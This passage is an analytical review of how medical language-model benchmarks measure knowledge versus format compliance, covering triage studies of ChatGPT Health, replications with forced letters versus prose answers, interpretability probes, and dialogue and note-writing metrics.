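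Dada and colleagues also found that medical models repeated themselves endlessly or ignored instructions, especially when the input was long. In a task that required diagnosis codes, some models invented codes by counting upwards. Medical training probably damaged the models' ability to follow instructions and handle long inputs, which their base models had learned in earlier training. It is unlikely to have erased medical knowledge.

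However, medical training may not have caused one of the largest declines. Dada and colleagues compared OpenBioLLM-8B with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, but Jeong and colleagues list its base model as the version without instruction tuning. OpenBioLLM-8B may therefore have scored lower because it never had the instruction training of the model it was compared with. Without OpenBioLLM-8B, the Llama 3 group's average loss shrinks to 1 point on MedNLI but is still 15 points on LongHealth.

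Only BioMistral-7B-DARE improved on all six tasks. Its base model was an early version of Mistral 7B, and the next general version beat BioMistral-7B-DARE on all six. Here, better general training helped more than medical training, even on clinical documents.

### A test that checks only the format

Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the damage directly in *ClinFusion*, which introduces a model of the same name for medical images and text, and a test called MedIF-Bench. "IF" stands for instruction following, but the overall score covers only formatting. A program checks each reply for set patterns, and the score is the percentage of replies that match the required output format, so a correctly formatted reply gets full marks even if its diagnosis is wrong.

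General models did well on this test, but several medical models did not. The smaller version of Lingshu, a medical adaptation of a general model with strong scores, got 80.4, and the larger version got 82.6. MedGemma-1.5-4B-IT got only 27.4. It also scored 2.25% on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice exam, which is less than random guessing should earn. Yuan and colleagues checked its replies by hand and blame its failure to use the required formats. That is plausible, because even a model that knew nothing should do no worse than guessing if the scorer could read its answers.

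Medical training does not always have this effect. The two versions of ClinFusion scored 98.1 and 98.9, though their developers also designed the test. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are no longer among the newest models, scored 96.0 and 96.6.

Such high scores also limit how much format compliance can explain. On MedXpertQA, a set of very hard medical questions, the smaller ClinFusion model scored 20.0 and the larger one 26.7, and the strongest commercial models did better than both. Format compliance can't explain much of the difference between models that nearly always comply, so the gaps must come mainly from something else, such as knowledge or reasoning. This is evidence against applying the strong form of the sceptical claim to hard exam questions, at least for models of this quality.

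### Why the lack of a gain is ambiguous

As with retrieved text, if medical training doesn't improve scores on a task, that is only weak evidence that the task needs no medical knowledge, because the base model may already have that knowledge.

An experiment that only adds medical training can't measure how much of a test depends on medical knowledge, because the base model may already have most of that knowledge. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 answers in a test require a medical fact, and that the base model already knows the fact in 580 cases. Perfect medical training could then add only 20 correct answers, or 2 percentage points. If the training also made the model break the format in 30 other answers that it would have got right, its score would fall by 1 point, even though most of the test depends on medical knowledge. The greatest possible gain would also be 2 points on a 1,000-answer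 test in which only 20 answers require a medical fact and the base model knows none of them.

Jeong and colleagues note that almost all the medical models they tested had trained mainly on text from PubMed, which is often included in the text commonly used to train general models too. Some of the medical training may therefore have repeated what the base models had already read. After training on the exam datasets, medical models based on Llama 3 also tended to beat their base models less often than those based on the older Llama 2, as one would expect if newer general models already know more medicine.

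To show that a task needs little medical knowledge, researchers must test people who lack it, such as the lay workers who marked disease names. Comparisons with base models instead help explain leaderboard rankings. They suggest that when a medical model ranks above or below a general one, the medical text in its training often isn't the reason.

### Textbooks compared with patient records

*Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* varied the type of medical training while keeping the number of training tokens constant. It started with versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B that had no instruction tuning. One copy of each model was trained on textbook material and questions about general medical facts, another on questions about individual patients, and three more on mixtures of the two.

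On MedQA, the type of training material hardly mattered. Qwen scored 50.4% before the additional medical training, 56.3% after training on the textbook material and 56.4% after training on the patient cases. The results were very different on ClinicalBench, the paper's own test, in which a model reads part of a hospital record and predicts what the rest contains. The table shows Qwen's scores and those of the official instruction-tuned Qwen model, which had none of the additional medical training.

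| Task | Before training | Official instruction-tuned model | Textbook training | Patient-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital service | 34 | 50 | 59 | 73 |
| Main diagnosis | 72 | 75 | 76 | 83 |
| Destination after discharge | 15 | 43 | 26 | 52 |
| Discharge medication (F1) | 19.4 | 16.0 | 16.2 | 30.2 |

The paper interprets this as a gap between knowing facts, which textbooks teach, and applying them, which patient cases teach. But much of the patient-case training data and all of ClinicalBench came from MIMIC-III, the database of intensive-care records, and both hid the later parts of each record in the same way. The training tasks also covered the test's main subjects, which are diagnosis, treatment and where patients went after discharge, so the model may simply have practised for the test.

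General instruction tuning accounts for some of the gains. In predicting where patients go after discharge, Qwen's official instruction-tuned model scored 28 points higher than the base model, about three-quarters of the 37-point gain from training on patient cases. Llama gained 28 points from instruction tuning and 41 from patient cases. This task seems to depend largely on understanding the question and knowing which answers are possible. For discharge medication, instruction tuning did not help Qwen, but patient cases helped a lot. That gain could come from better clinical judgment or from learning what doctors in this database usually prescribed.

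If training on patient cases mainly improved clinical reasoning, it should also help with questions from other sources that describe patients. The next table shows by how many points the model trained on patient cases outscored the one trained on textbooks.

| Test about individual patients | Same source as the patient-case training? | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBench, destination after discharge | Yes | +26.0 | +26.0 |
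| ClinicalBench, main diagnosis | Yes | +7.0 | +17.0 |
| MedMCQA, patient questions | Yes | +4.4 | +3.0 |
| MedQA, Steps 2 and 3 | No | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Medbullets | No | +0.6 | −1.6 |

The advantage is large on ClinicalBench and mostly small elsewhere, so familiarity with the task probably explains a good part of it. The comparison isn't perfect, since the tests from other sources are multiple-choice exams, which may reward different skills from tasks based on hospital records. Testing the models on another hospital's records could have separated these explanations, as could leaving one ClinicalBench task out of the training, much as Peng and colleagues left out one dataset at a time.

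The results with mixed training data also fit the familiarity explanation. When patient cases made up only a quarter of Qwen's training data, it scored 83 on the main diagnosis and 53 on the destination after discharge, as high as with patient cases alone. A model can learn the form of a task and its usual answers from relatively few examples. For discharge medication, the same mixture reached an F1 of only 23.0, so training on many patient cases helped more with that task.

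Separate tests covered the two directions of reasoning, using only diseases that appeared in both kinds of training material. Qwen named the right disease from typical symptoms 35.1% of the time after training on patient cases and 30.2% after training on textbooks. When given a disease and asked for its symptoms, it scored 64.7 after textbooks and 57.7 after patient cases. Some of what patient cases taught therefore carried over to short questions without a hospital record. But each model was better at the direction it was trained on, which again makes it hard to separate knowledge from familiarity.

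The authors also assigned a cause to each error Qwen made on multiple-choice questions after training, and they attributed few to format. After training on patient cases, Qwen made 261 errors, of which they attributed 182 to missing knowledge and seven to format. After training on an equal mixture of textbooks and patient cases, it made 262 errors, four of which they attributed to format.

The training may have improved Qwen's score partly by teaching it how to answer multiple-choice questions, since Qwen started without instruction tuning. The paper also sorts the questions by how much knowledge and reasoning they require. Its percentages imply that there were 833 questions, and that textbook training reduced Qwen's errors from 340 to 273. Of the 67 errors removed, 33 were on questions classified as requiring little knowledge or reasoning. Training on patient cases removed 79 errors, 28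 of them on such questions.

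## The same triage cases answered with a letter and in prose

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. It takes medical knowledge, unlike copying a dose from a hospital note, so the format of the answer might matter less. In 2026, researchers gave language models the same triage cases in several formats. They first questioned a widely reported finding about ChatGPT Health, then looked for the effect of format inside the models.

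### A failure rate that rests on four vignettes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only the symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Each of these 60 case descriptions had 16 variants. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, and some added a friend's opinion about how serious the problem was, or an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. The team sent each of the resulting 960 prompts in a new conversation.

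The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, write a short explanation, state its confidence and choose one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: arrange an appointment some time in the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention within one to two days
- D: leave for the emergency room immediately

If it would normally have asked a question first, it had to choose a letter anyway.

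Three physicians decided which letters were correct. For half of the vignettes they accepted one letter, and for the other half they accepted two neighbouring letters. Only four vignettes had D as the sole correct answer. They describe two patients, one whose asthma attack is not fully responding to his inhaler and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. With 16 variants each, the four vignettes produced 64 answers. ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of them, which gives the 51.6%. In the supplement to their article, Ramaswamy and colleagues list the misses for each vignette:

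| Emergency vignette | Answers of C instead of D |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The variants of a vignette are nearly the same case, so these 64 answers carry far less information than 64 different emergencies would. The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, and without him the rate would be 5 out of 32, or 16%. The team later tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Adding those to the original 64 would lower the rate to 17%. All of these rates depend on which emergencies the researchers included, so none is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The press release from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies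 Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), gave the original miss rate as more than half but left out the number of cases.

The choice between C and D also rarely affected the score. The physicians accepted both letters on 24 other vignettes, where ChatGPT Health chose C 72.7% of the time without losing points. Choosing C lost points only on the four vignettes where the physicians required D.

Missing facts don't seem to explain the asthma errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, then noted that he could still speak in full sentences, and chose C. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that it recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing, which would be a failure of clinical judgment. But several explanations accompanying a C called for "prompt"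 treatment or evaluation, which sounds more urgent than an appointment in two days.

### Objections to the forced letter

A reviewer had asked the team to let the model answer freely and then sort its replies into the four categories. According to the published *Peer Review File*, the team kept the letters because a fixed format makes the results reproducible and leaves less room for subjective interpretation. They did not try other prompts, but they added a sentence to the article acknowledging that open-ended answers might be more hedged. They also argued that real patients describe their symptoms less completely than the vignettes do, so ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better in real use.

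OpenAI objected to the method as well. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson argued that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations with follow-up questions, not for a verdict on a single message. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes a member of OpenAI's health team who reran the released cases, let the model reply naturally, and found that it asked for more context in more than 80% of the worrying ones. Forcing the model to answer with a letter had evidently suppressed some sensible questions. But asking a question isn't the same as sending a patient to hospital, and the quoted passage gives no figure for how often the model told patients to go.

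### One asthma case with and without the letter

In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera published the first version of *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, a partial replication. They had no access to ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested five general models that were current at the time. Their first study used 17 cases of their own, which language models had generated under a physician's direction. The cases included a patient with asthma and one with ketoacidosis.

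Each model received the same asthma case 25 times with a forced letter and 25 times with permission to answer in prose. A third condition restored all the instructions from the original prompt. The table gives the share of answers that recommended emergency care:

| Model | Forced letter | Prose | All original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% | 55% |
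| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three models therefore looked dangerous or safe depending only on how they had to answer. The original prompt's other rules mattered much less. When the team added the ban on outside information, the ban on questions and the word limit one at a time, GPT-5.2's score on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases did not change.

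This effect is large, but it comes from a single case, and even there the letter did not always cause the error. In another part of the study, the models read the asthma case in three different wordings, five times each, and answered with a letter. With the structured clinical wording, GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models never chose the emergency option. With a brief message like one a patient might type, all five models chose it every time. Claude Opus got both wordings right but failed all five times on a longer message in everyday language. The forced letter therefore seems to cause errors when combined with particular wordings, which differ between models.

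Across all 17 cases, the models read the same patients' messages and were right 63.6% of the time under the original rules and 70.1% of the time in prose. Under the original rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 72.4% and Claude Sonnet came last with 56.5%, a gap of 16 points. In prose, Claude Opus led with 72.4% and Gemini 3 Flash came last with 66.8%, a gap of under 6 points, while Claude Sonnet rose to third. If the strong form of the sceptical claim were true, we would expect a change in format to shrink the differences between models and reorder them, as it did here. With only 17 cases, though, the exact order doesn't mean much.

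### The original vignettes in four formats

The version of October 2026 adds a second study, which used the original 60 vignettes without the added opinions and obstacles. This time Fraile Navarro and colleagues varied the wording and the answer format separately. They rewrote each vignette as a message from a patient while keeping all the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. The original ketoacidosis vignette, for example, lists laboratory values with units and normal ranges. In the rewrite, the patient mentions "something called the anion gap". Six models answered, and their average accuracy was as follows:

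| | Letter | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

With the original wording, the answer format made almost no difference. With the patient wording, prose answers scored 5.7 points lower than letter answers, the opposite of what the first study had found.

The loss probably arose after the models had read the message, either in the advice they wrote or in how that advice was scored. If the models had struggled to understand patients' language, the patient wording should have lowered their scores with letters too, but the table shows that those scores rose slightly.

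The effect again varied by model. On the patient wording, four of the six models scored 4 to 13 points higher with letters than in prose, while the two Gemini models' scores differed by less than two points between the formats.

The format mattered much more on the four emergency vignettes. The next table shows how many answers counted as recommending the emergency department. Two language models judged the prose answers, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

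| Vignette | Original wording, letter | Original wording, prose | Patient wording, letter | Patient wording, prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
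| Emergency under-triage | 16.7% | 35.4% | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The 50% in the last column is close to the original 51.6% only by coincidence. ChatGPT Health originally never missed the ketoacidosis patient who reported only symptoms, but here that vignette accounts for nearly a third of the misses.

The 16.7% is also a poor measure of how much safer these models are than ChatGPT Health. It comes only from the four unaltered vignettes, and ChatGPT Health's result on those, one miss in four answers, is too small a sample for a comparison.

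### How advice to be seen today became a miss

The prose answers for the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis were all much the same: this looked like ketoacidosis, and he should check his glucose and ketones immediately, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. For the asthma patient with symptoms only, the advice was to get care within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

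The four-letter scale has no option for same-day care. C allows up to two days, and D means the emergency room now. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it, so they usually labeled same-day advice C, which counted as under-triage. All 48 labels below D in the patient-wording prose condition were C.

A model that has to choose a letter itself faces the same gap in the scale. If it picks D because "today" is sooner than C allows, it scores a point for what could be the same medical opinion.

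It is uncertain whether the C answers were medically wrong. A physician who audited some of the outputs read two of these same-day answers and agreed that they literally meant C, but also considered C appropriate and the advice safe. The physician disagreed with the original study's conclusion that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency room. On the sampled answers that had been hard to score, the physician's own choice matched the reference letters less than half the time. The audit doesn't overturn the reference answers, because it was one doctor reading 24 answers, while the three doctors in the original study had agreed closely with one another. But it suggests that some of the errors in such tests are disagreements between doctors.

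The two judges provide the clearest evidence about scoring because they read identical answers, so the models' medical knowledge can't explain differences between their scores. For the emergency vignettes in their original wording, the counts in the table imply that one judge found under-triage in 11 of 24 prose answers (46%) and the other in 6 (25%). Most of this difference comes from a single vignette, the ketoacidosis patient with symptoms only.

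Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication, but this disagreement partly supports the defence they gave their reviewer. Sorting free answers into four categories does involve subjective interpretation, and a forced letter avoids it. However, the same ambiguity remains in the model's choice of letter, where nobody can inspect it.

A scoring scheme can also allow for answers that don't exactly match the expected one. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a comparison of newer models on questions about breathing problems, counted acceptable answers separately from exact matches and had another category for answers without an explicit recommendation. Counting acceptable answers as correct raised ChatGPT-5.5 from 77.3% to 88.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 70.7% to 82.0% and Grok 4.1 from 63.3%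 to 75.3%. All three gained 11 to 12 points and their ranking stayed the same, which fits the weak form of the sceptical claim but not the strong one.

### Changed advice or changed scoring

The first version of the replication attributed the failures to making the models answer with a letter, and its title ruled out model capability as the cause. In October, Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed the title and withdrew the general claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage. They now conclude that measured accuracy depends on the format, but that their design can't show whether the failures come from format or capability.

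They attribute the conflict between their two studies mainly to the extra step of turning a prose answer into a letter, which the forced-letter answers never went through. They also attribute it partly to the cases, because some patient messages in the first study left out measurements, while the second study kept every fact. The first study had also removed several instructions at once.

That step is also why the second study can't settle the matter. Each format produced its own answers, so a model may have given different advice as well as receiving a different kind of scoring. Suppose L is a model's score when it answers with a letter, and P is its score when judges read its prose. Let M be the score it would get if it chose the letter for its own prose advice. Then

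L − P = (L − M) + (M − P)

The first bracket is the effect of changed advice, and the second is the effect of changed scoring. The study measured L and P but not M.

In the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case with the patient wording, L was 12 out of 12 and P was 3 or 6 out of 12. If the models would have attached a D to all their same-day advice, M would be 12, and the whole difference between L and P would come from scoring. If they would have attached a C wherever the judges did, M would equal P, and the models must have become more cautious when they had to choose a letter. Researchers could estimate M by asking each model, after it writes its advice, which letter fits that advice best. The estimate would be imperfect, because the model might change its mind while choosing.

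The authors acknowledge other flaws in the comparison. With the original wording, the model gave an explanation and a confidence score along with the letter, but with the patient wording it could write only the letter. Having to explain the answer may account for some of the difference between those two conditions.

One of their earlier checks also shows that format alone does not explain the results. They gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 the exact original symptoms-only prompts for the two emergency patients, in all 16 variants. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in all 32 answers and Claude Opus in only 16. Claude Opus sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency room in all eight variants without a friend's opinion about the symptoms, but in only one of the eight that included one. Both models had to answer in the same format, so the difference between them must come from something else,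 and being swayed by a friend's remark is a weakness in clinical judgment.

The prose answers are also hard to reduce to a single score. By a keyword count, 60% of them made emergency care conditional on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading, and 37% asked the patient a question. The researchers had to score these answers as final decisions, even though they were the start of a consultation. A longer exchange would test abilities that neither format tests.

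### Three small models with opposite results

A third study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), used open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect. It tested Gemma 3, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B on the same 60 vignettes. For each wording, the case description was identical in both formats, but the letter format added a block of instructions with the four options at the end. Two language models again judged the prose answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it.

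The table shows by how many percentage points prose scored higher or lower than letters:

| Model | Patient wording | Original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +16.7 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −10.0 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.7 | −5.0 |

Having to choose a letter hurt the smallest model and helped the other two. Only the two Gemma results for the patient wording were statistically significant, so the direction of the effect on Qwen is uncertain. Listed options can help a model by showing it what kind of answer to give, much as they did on the exam about an invented organ.

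These results are some of the best evidence for the strong form in this exchange. With the patient wording, the larger Gemma model beat the smaller one by 81.7% to 55.0% when both answered with letters. In prose, both scored 71.7%. The letter scores alone would make the larger model look far better at triage, which the prose scores don't support.

The smaller model got 14 cases right only in prose. In almost all of them, the correct answer was C, and the model wrote advice that the judges read as C but chose B when it had to give a letter. The researchers then tried all 23 other ways of assigning the four letters to the options, without changing the options' wording. The model's average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, nearly as high as its score in prose. Its choice of letter varied with the assignment, so a general preference for B doesn't explain the errors. Something about the usual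 order, with A as the mildest option and D as the most urgent, seems to have led it to choose an answer one step too mild. Neither of these two scores involved a judge, so this part of the gap between letters and prose can't come from how someone interpreted the prose.

Relabelling the options barely changed the accuracy of the other two models, so something else must cause their gap between letters and prose. Conditional answers don't explain it either. When the judges could use a fifth label for answers that deferred the decision, they agreed on it for only four of the larger Gemma model's answers, two of Qwen's and none of the smaller Gemma's.

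### What the researchers looked for inside the models

The answer format could change how a model represents the patient's condition, or it could change only how the model turns that representation into an answer. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues used two tools to try to distinguish these possibilities.

A language model reads text in tokens, from left to right, and at every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token. In the smaller Gemma model, each list has 2,560 numbers. Together they represent what the model has computed so far, but a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each list as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can check which texts activate a feature. The autoencoders for the Gemma models had 16,384 features per layer. For each layer they examined,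 the team picked three that were active on medical text and seldom on anything else.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something about a text from a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. Here the inputs were the activations of the autoencoder's features, and the probe had to predict whether the emergency room was among the correct answers, as it was for 28 of the 60 cases. A probe's success shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to read out, but not that the model uses it.

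The team measured the probes' success by AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen emergency case a higher total than a randomly chosen case of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. They applied the probes at two places, the case description and the last token before the model begins its answer:

| Model | Case description, letter | Case description, prose | Before the answer, letter | Before the answer, prose |
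|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

Urgency was easy to detect in both formats while the models were processing the case. The activity of the three medical features also nearly always peaked in the case description, whichever format followed.

At the token where the model is about to choose its letter, the medical features were inactive in all 60 cases and all three models. Some other features were strongly active there but not before a prose answer, and most of these had responded to the instructions rather than to the description of the patient. For the larger Gemma model, the team also used a tool that translates internal activity into sentences. At that same token, the sentences were mainly about the multiple-choice task and secondarily about the medical content.

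The paper concludes from this that the format probably affects how the model selects its answer, not how it reads the case. If so, a wrong letter doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to recognise an emergency.

### Reasons for caution about the internal evidence

The similarity between formats during reading is much less informative than it looks. These models process text from left to right, and the answer instructions came after the case, so they could not have influenced how a model read about the patient. The paper acknowledges that this guarantees some of the similarity. A stronger test would put the instructions first and check whether urgency is still as easy to detect while the model reads the description. A separate experiment with the smaller Gemma model did move the instructions to the start, but it used probes to predict which cases would change from right to wrong,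 or from wrong to right, between formats. Moving the instructions changed how well some of those predictions worked, so their position evidently affects what the model computes.

AUC drops before the answer whether the model responds with a letter or in prose, and for Qwen it falls to chance in both formats. Because the drop is about the same in each, it can't explain why their scores differ.

Information about urgency may also be present when the AUC is low. Qwen chose a correct letter for 75% of the cases even though the probe detected nothing about urgency just before the answer. Qwen must have used information that the probe missed, perhaps because a later layer retrieved it from the case description. The inactive medical features are similarly limited as evidence. They are only three of thousands, chosen because they distinguish medical from non-medical text, and that distinction would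 be of little use in deciding between C and D. In the larger Gemma model, the sentence-translating tool still found medical content just before the answer in all 60 cases, though not as the main subject.

The team also switched off the features it had linked to the format, or pushed the smaller Gemma model's activity in the corresponding direction, but this changed at most 2 of the model's 60 letter answers. If those features caused the format effect, changing them should have altered many more. The team therefore treats its findings as correlations. It plans to copy the internal state from one format into the other at the moment of decision, which would test more directly whether that state determines the answer.

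## Dialogue tasks and the handling of long or scattered input

In the triage tests, the model received the whole case in one message. In a consultation, the facts come out over many turns in the patient's own words, and some come out only if the doctor asks. Some benchmarks built on medical conversations only require the model to label a finished conversation, while others make it run the consultation.

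### Labelling a finished consultation

*A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents IMCS-21, a set of 4,116 online consultations about ten childhood illnesses. Models earn points for marking symptoms, drugs and examinations, and for sorting each utterance into one of 16 types, such as asking about a symptom. They must also mark each symptom as present, absent or uncertain, as in the item about the coughing baby.

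Nearly 40% of the symptoms mentioned in these dialogues are absent or uncertain, so a model has to work out whether the patient has each symptom as well as find the mention. BERT reached an F1 of 81 on symptoms that were present but only 47 on absent ones. The doctor often names a symptom in a question and the patient denies it in the next message, so the model has to connect the two.

Extra medical training did not help with absent symptoms. MC-BERT, which was further trained on biomedical text, scored 41 on them. BERT's score rose to 54 when the team instead trained it to find and label each mention in the text. On the other labelling tasks, medical training changed scores by less than one point. For these older models, then, reading the conversation was a bigger obstacle than medical vocabulary.

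### Predicting the doctor's next reply

MedDialog (2020) contains 3.4 million Chinese consultations and about 260,000 English ones. The usual task is to write the doctor's next reply. *MidMed* (2023) adopts MedDialog's automatic metrics, all of which measure how many words or short phrases the model's reply shares with the doctor's.

This is a poor test of medical knowledge, because two good doctors may ask different questions at the same point. In *MKA* (2023), five models scored between 0.9% and 1.8% on BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words. The model with the highest BLEU-4 had the lowest score on METEOR, another overlap measure, and was the worst at predicting the words of the real replies. With so little overlap, a few stock phrases might change the ranking.

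Human ratings do not necessarily solve the problem. In *On the Generation of Medical Dialogues for COVID-19* (2020), five students rated replies for relevance, amount of medical information, and how much they sounded like a real doctor, but not for whether the advice was right. *Medical Dialogue Response Generation with Pivotal Information Recalling* (2022) adds an F1 for the medical terms shared by the generated reply and the doctor's reply. This measures medical content more directly, but it still treats one doctor's choice of topic as the only correct one.

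### Turning a conversation into a clinical note

*ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) contains 207 role-played visits, each with a clinical note. The model reads the conversation, about 1,300 tokens long, and writes the note. The main scores include ROUGE, which measures the words and phrases shared by the model's note and the reference note, and MEDCON, an F1 score for the UMLS medical concepts they share.

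A made-up example shows what can go wrong with word overlap. Suppose the reference note is "Patient denies chest pain. Continue metformin 500 mg twice daily." Two models write the following:

| Model's note | Medically correct? | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CP. Metformin 500 mg BID, unchanged. | Yes | 3 | 0.35 |
| Patient reports chest pain. Continue metformin 500 mg once daily. | No | 8 | 0.80 |

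"CP" and "BID" are common abbreviations for chest pain and twice daily. ROUGE-1 here is the F1 score for single-word overlap. The correct note has seven words, the reference has ten, and they share three, so the note's score is 2 × 3 / (7 + 10), or 0.35. The wrong note reports a symptom the patient denied and halves the daily dose, but it scores more than twice as high because it copies the reference's style.

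MEDCON would probably give the wrong note a perfect score because both notes mention chest pain and metformin. The metric checks whether a concept appears, not whether the note affirms or denies it.

The published results contain similar oddities. These are scores for complete notes on the first test set:

| System | ROUGE-1 | MEDCON |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the whole transcript | 32.8 | 55.7 |
| Another patient's note, chosen for similarity | 43.9 | 33.3 |
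| Text-davinci-002 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| BioBART | 49.5 | 43.1 |
| BART | 51.6 | 47.2 |
| BART with extra training on chat summaries | 53.5 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4 | 51.8 | 57.8 |

Another patient's note gets a higher ROUGE-1 score than the summary by Text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model. The unsummarized transcript gets nearly as high a MEDCON score as GPT-4's summary.

The three BART models were trained on the benchmark's own notes. Yim and colleagues say the best one led in ROUGE because it had learned the expected headings and standard examination phrases. Training BART to summarize everyday chats raised its scores, while BioBART, which has extra training on biomedical abstracts, scored lower than plain BART. BioBART also splits text into tokens differently, so its medical training may not be the cause of its lower scores.

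Headings had a large effect on the scores for individual parts of the note. BART's ROUGE-1 for the physical examination was 0.6 when one model wrote the whole note at once and 49.8 when a separately trained model wrote each part. BART can handle only 1,024 tokens, so some findings were probably missing from the complete notes. But the scoring program also uses headings to find each part, so it cannot find an examination without one, even if the findings are there. Headings differ between doctors and hospitals, and there is no universal standard.

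Models with similar ROUGE scores can also differ in medical accuracy. One task in IMCS-21 is to summarize the consultation as a report. The models T5 and ProphetNet had nearly the same ROUGE-1 on this task, at 61.0 and 60.5, but T5's reports named the right disease 49% of the time and ProphetNet's 62%.

### Grading a reply against physicians' criteria

For the open-ended tasks in Medmarks, Warner and colleagues use language models as judges because overlap scores fail on synonyms and abbreviations. They mention that some judges can correct poor reference answers. This is useful, but it makes the score depend partly on the judge's medical knowledge.

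HealthBench, from OpenAI, gives the judge detailed criteria to check. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, according to *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026). The conversations are mostly with patients. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model writes only the next reply to a supplied conversation. The model can earn points for asking a good question but never has to use the answer.

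The criteria in *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* cover accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. Suppose a father writes that his baby has a fever and asks for two sentences of advice. Accuracy might depend on the temperature at which the reply recommends seeing a doctor, and completeness on whether it mentions the danger signs. Context awareness might require the model to ask how old the baby is. Communication quality would concern plain wording, and instruction following the two-sentence limit.

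Accuracy depends most directly on medical knowledge. Completeness needs it too, but a longer reply is more likely to cover the listed points, and here completeness conflicts with the father's request. Even a conversational step such as asking the baby's age requires knowing that fever is more dangerous in very young babies. A HealthBench total therefore mixes knowledge with other abilities, much as extraction scores do, so the scores for the separate categories are more informative.

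Warner and colleagues replaced HealthBench's original judge, GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 mini to save time and money, so their scores may not be directly comparable with those from the original judge.

### The same patients as written cases and as conversations

To measure how much the conversation itself lowers a model's performance, researchers have to keep the patient's illness the same and change how the model receives the facts. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. In its method, CRAFT-MD, one language model plays the patient and answers in everyday language based on the written case, while the model under test asks questions until it is ready to diagnose.

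The team also tested two formats in between. In one, the model saw only the patient's opening description and could not ask anything. In the other, it received a one-paragraph summary of the conversation, containing only what the patient had revealed. With four diagnoses to choose from, these now very old models had the following accuracy:

| Model | Written case | Conversation | Opening description only | Summary of the conversation |
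|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 52.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 43.5% | 50.7% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 42.6% | 44.8% | 51.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 31.9% | 30.4% | 33.5% |

LLaMA-2 scored 39.5% on the exam-style questions, which is not good when guessing would give 25%. Harvard Medical School nevertheless says in its account of the study that all four models did well on these questions.

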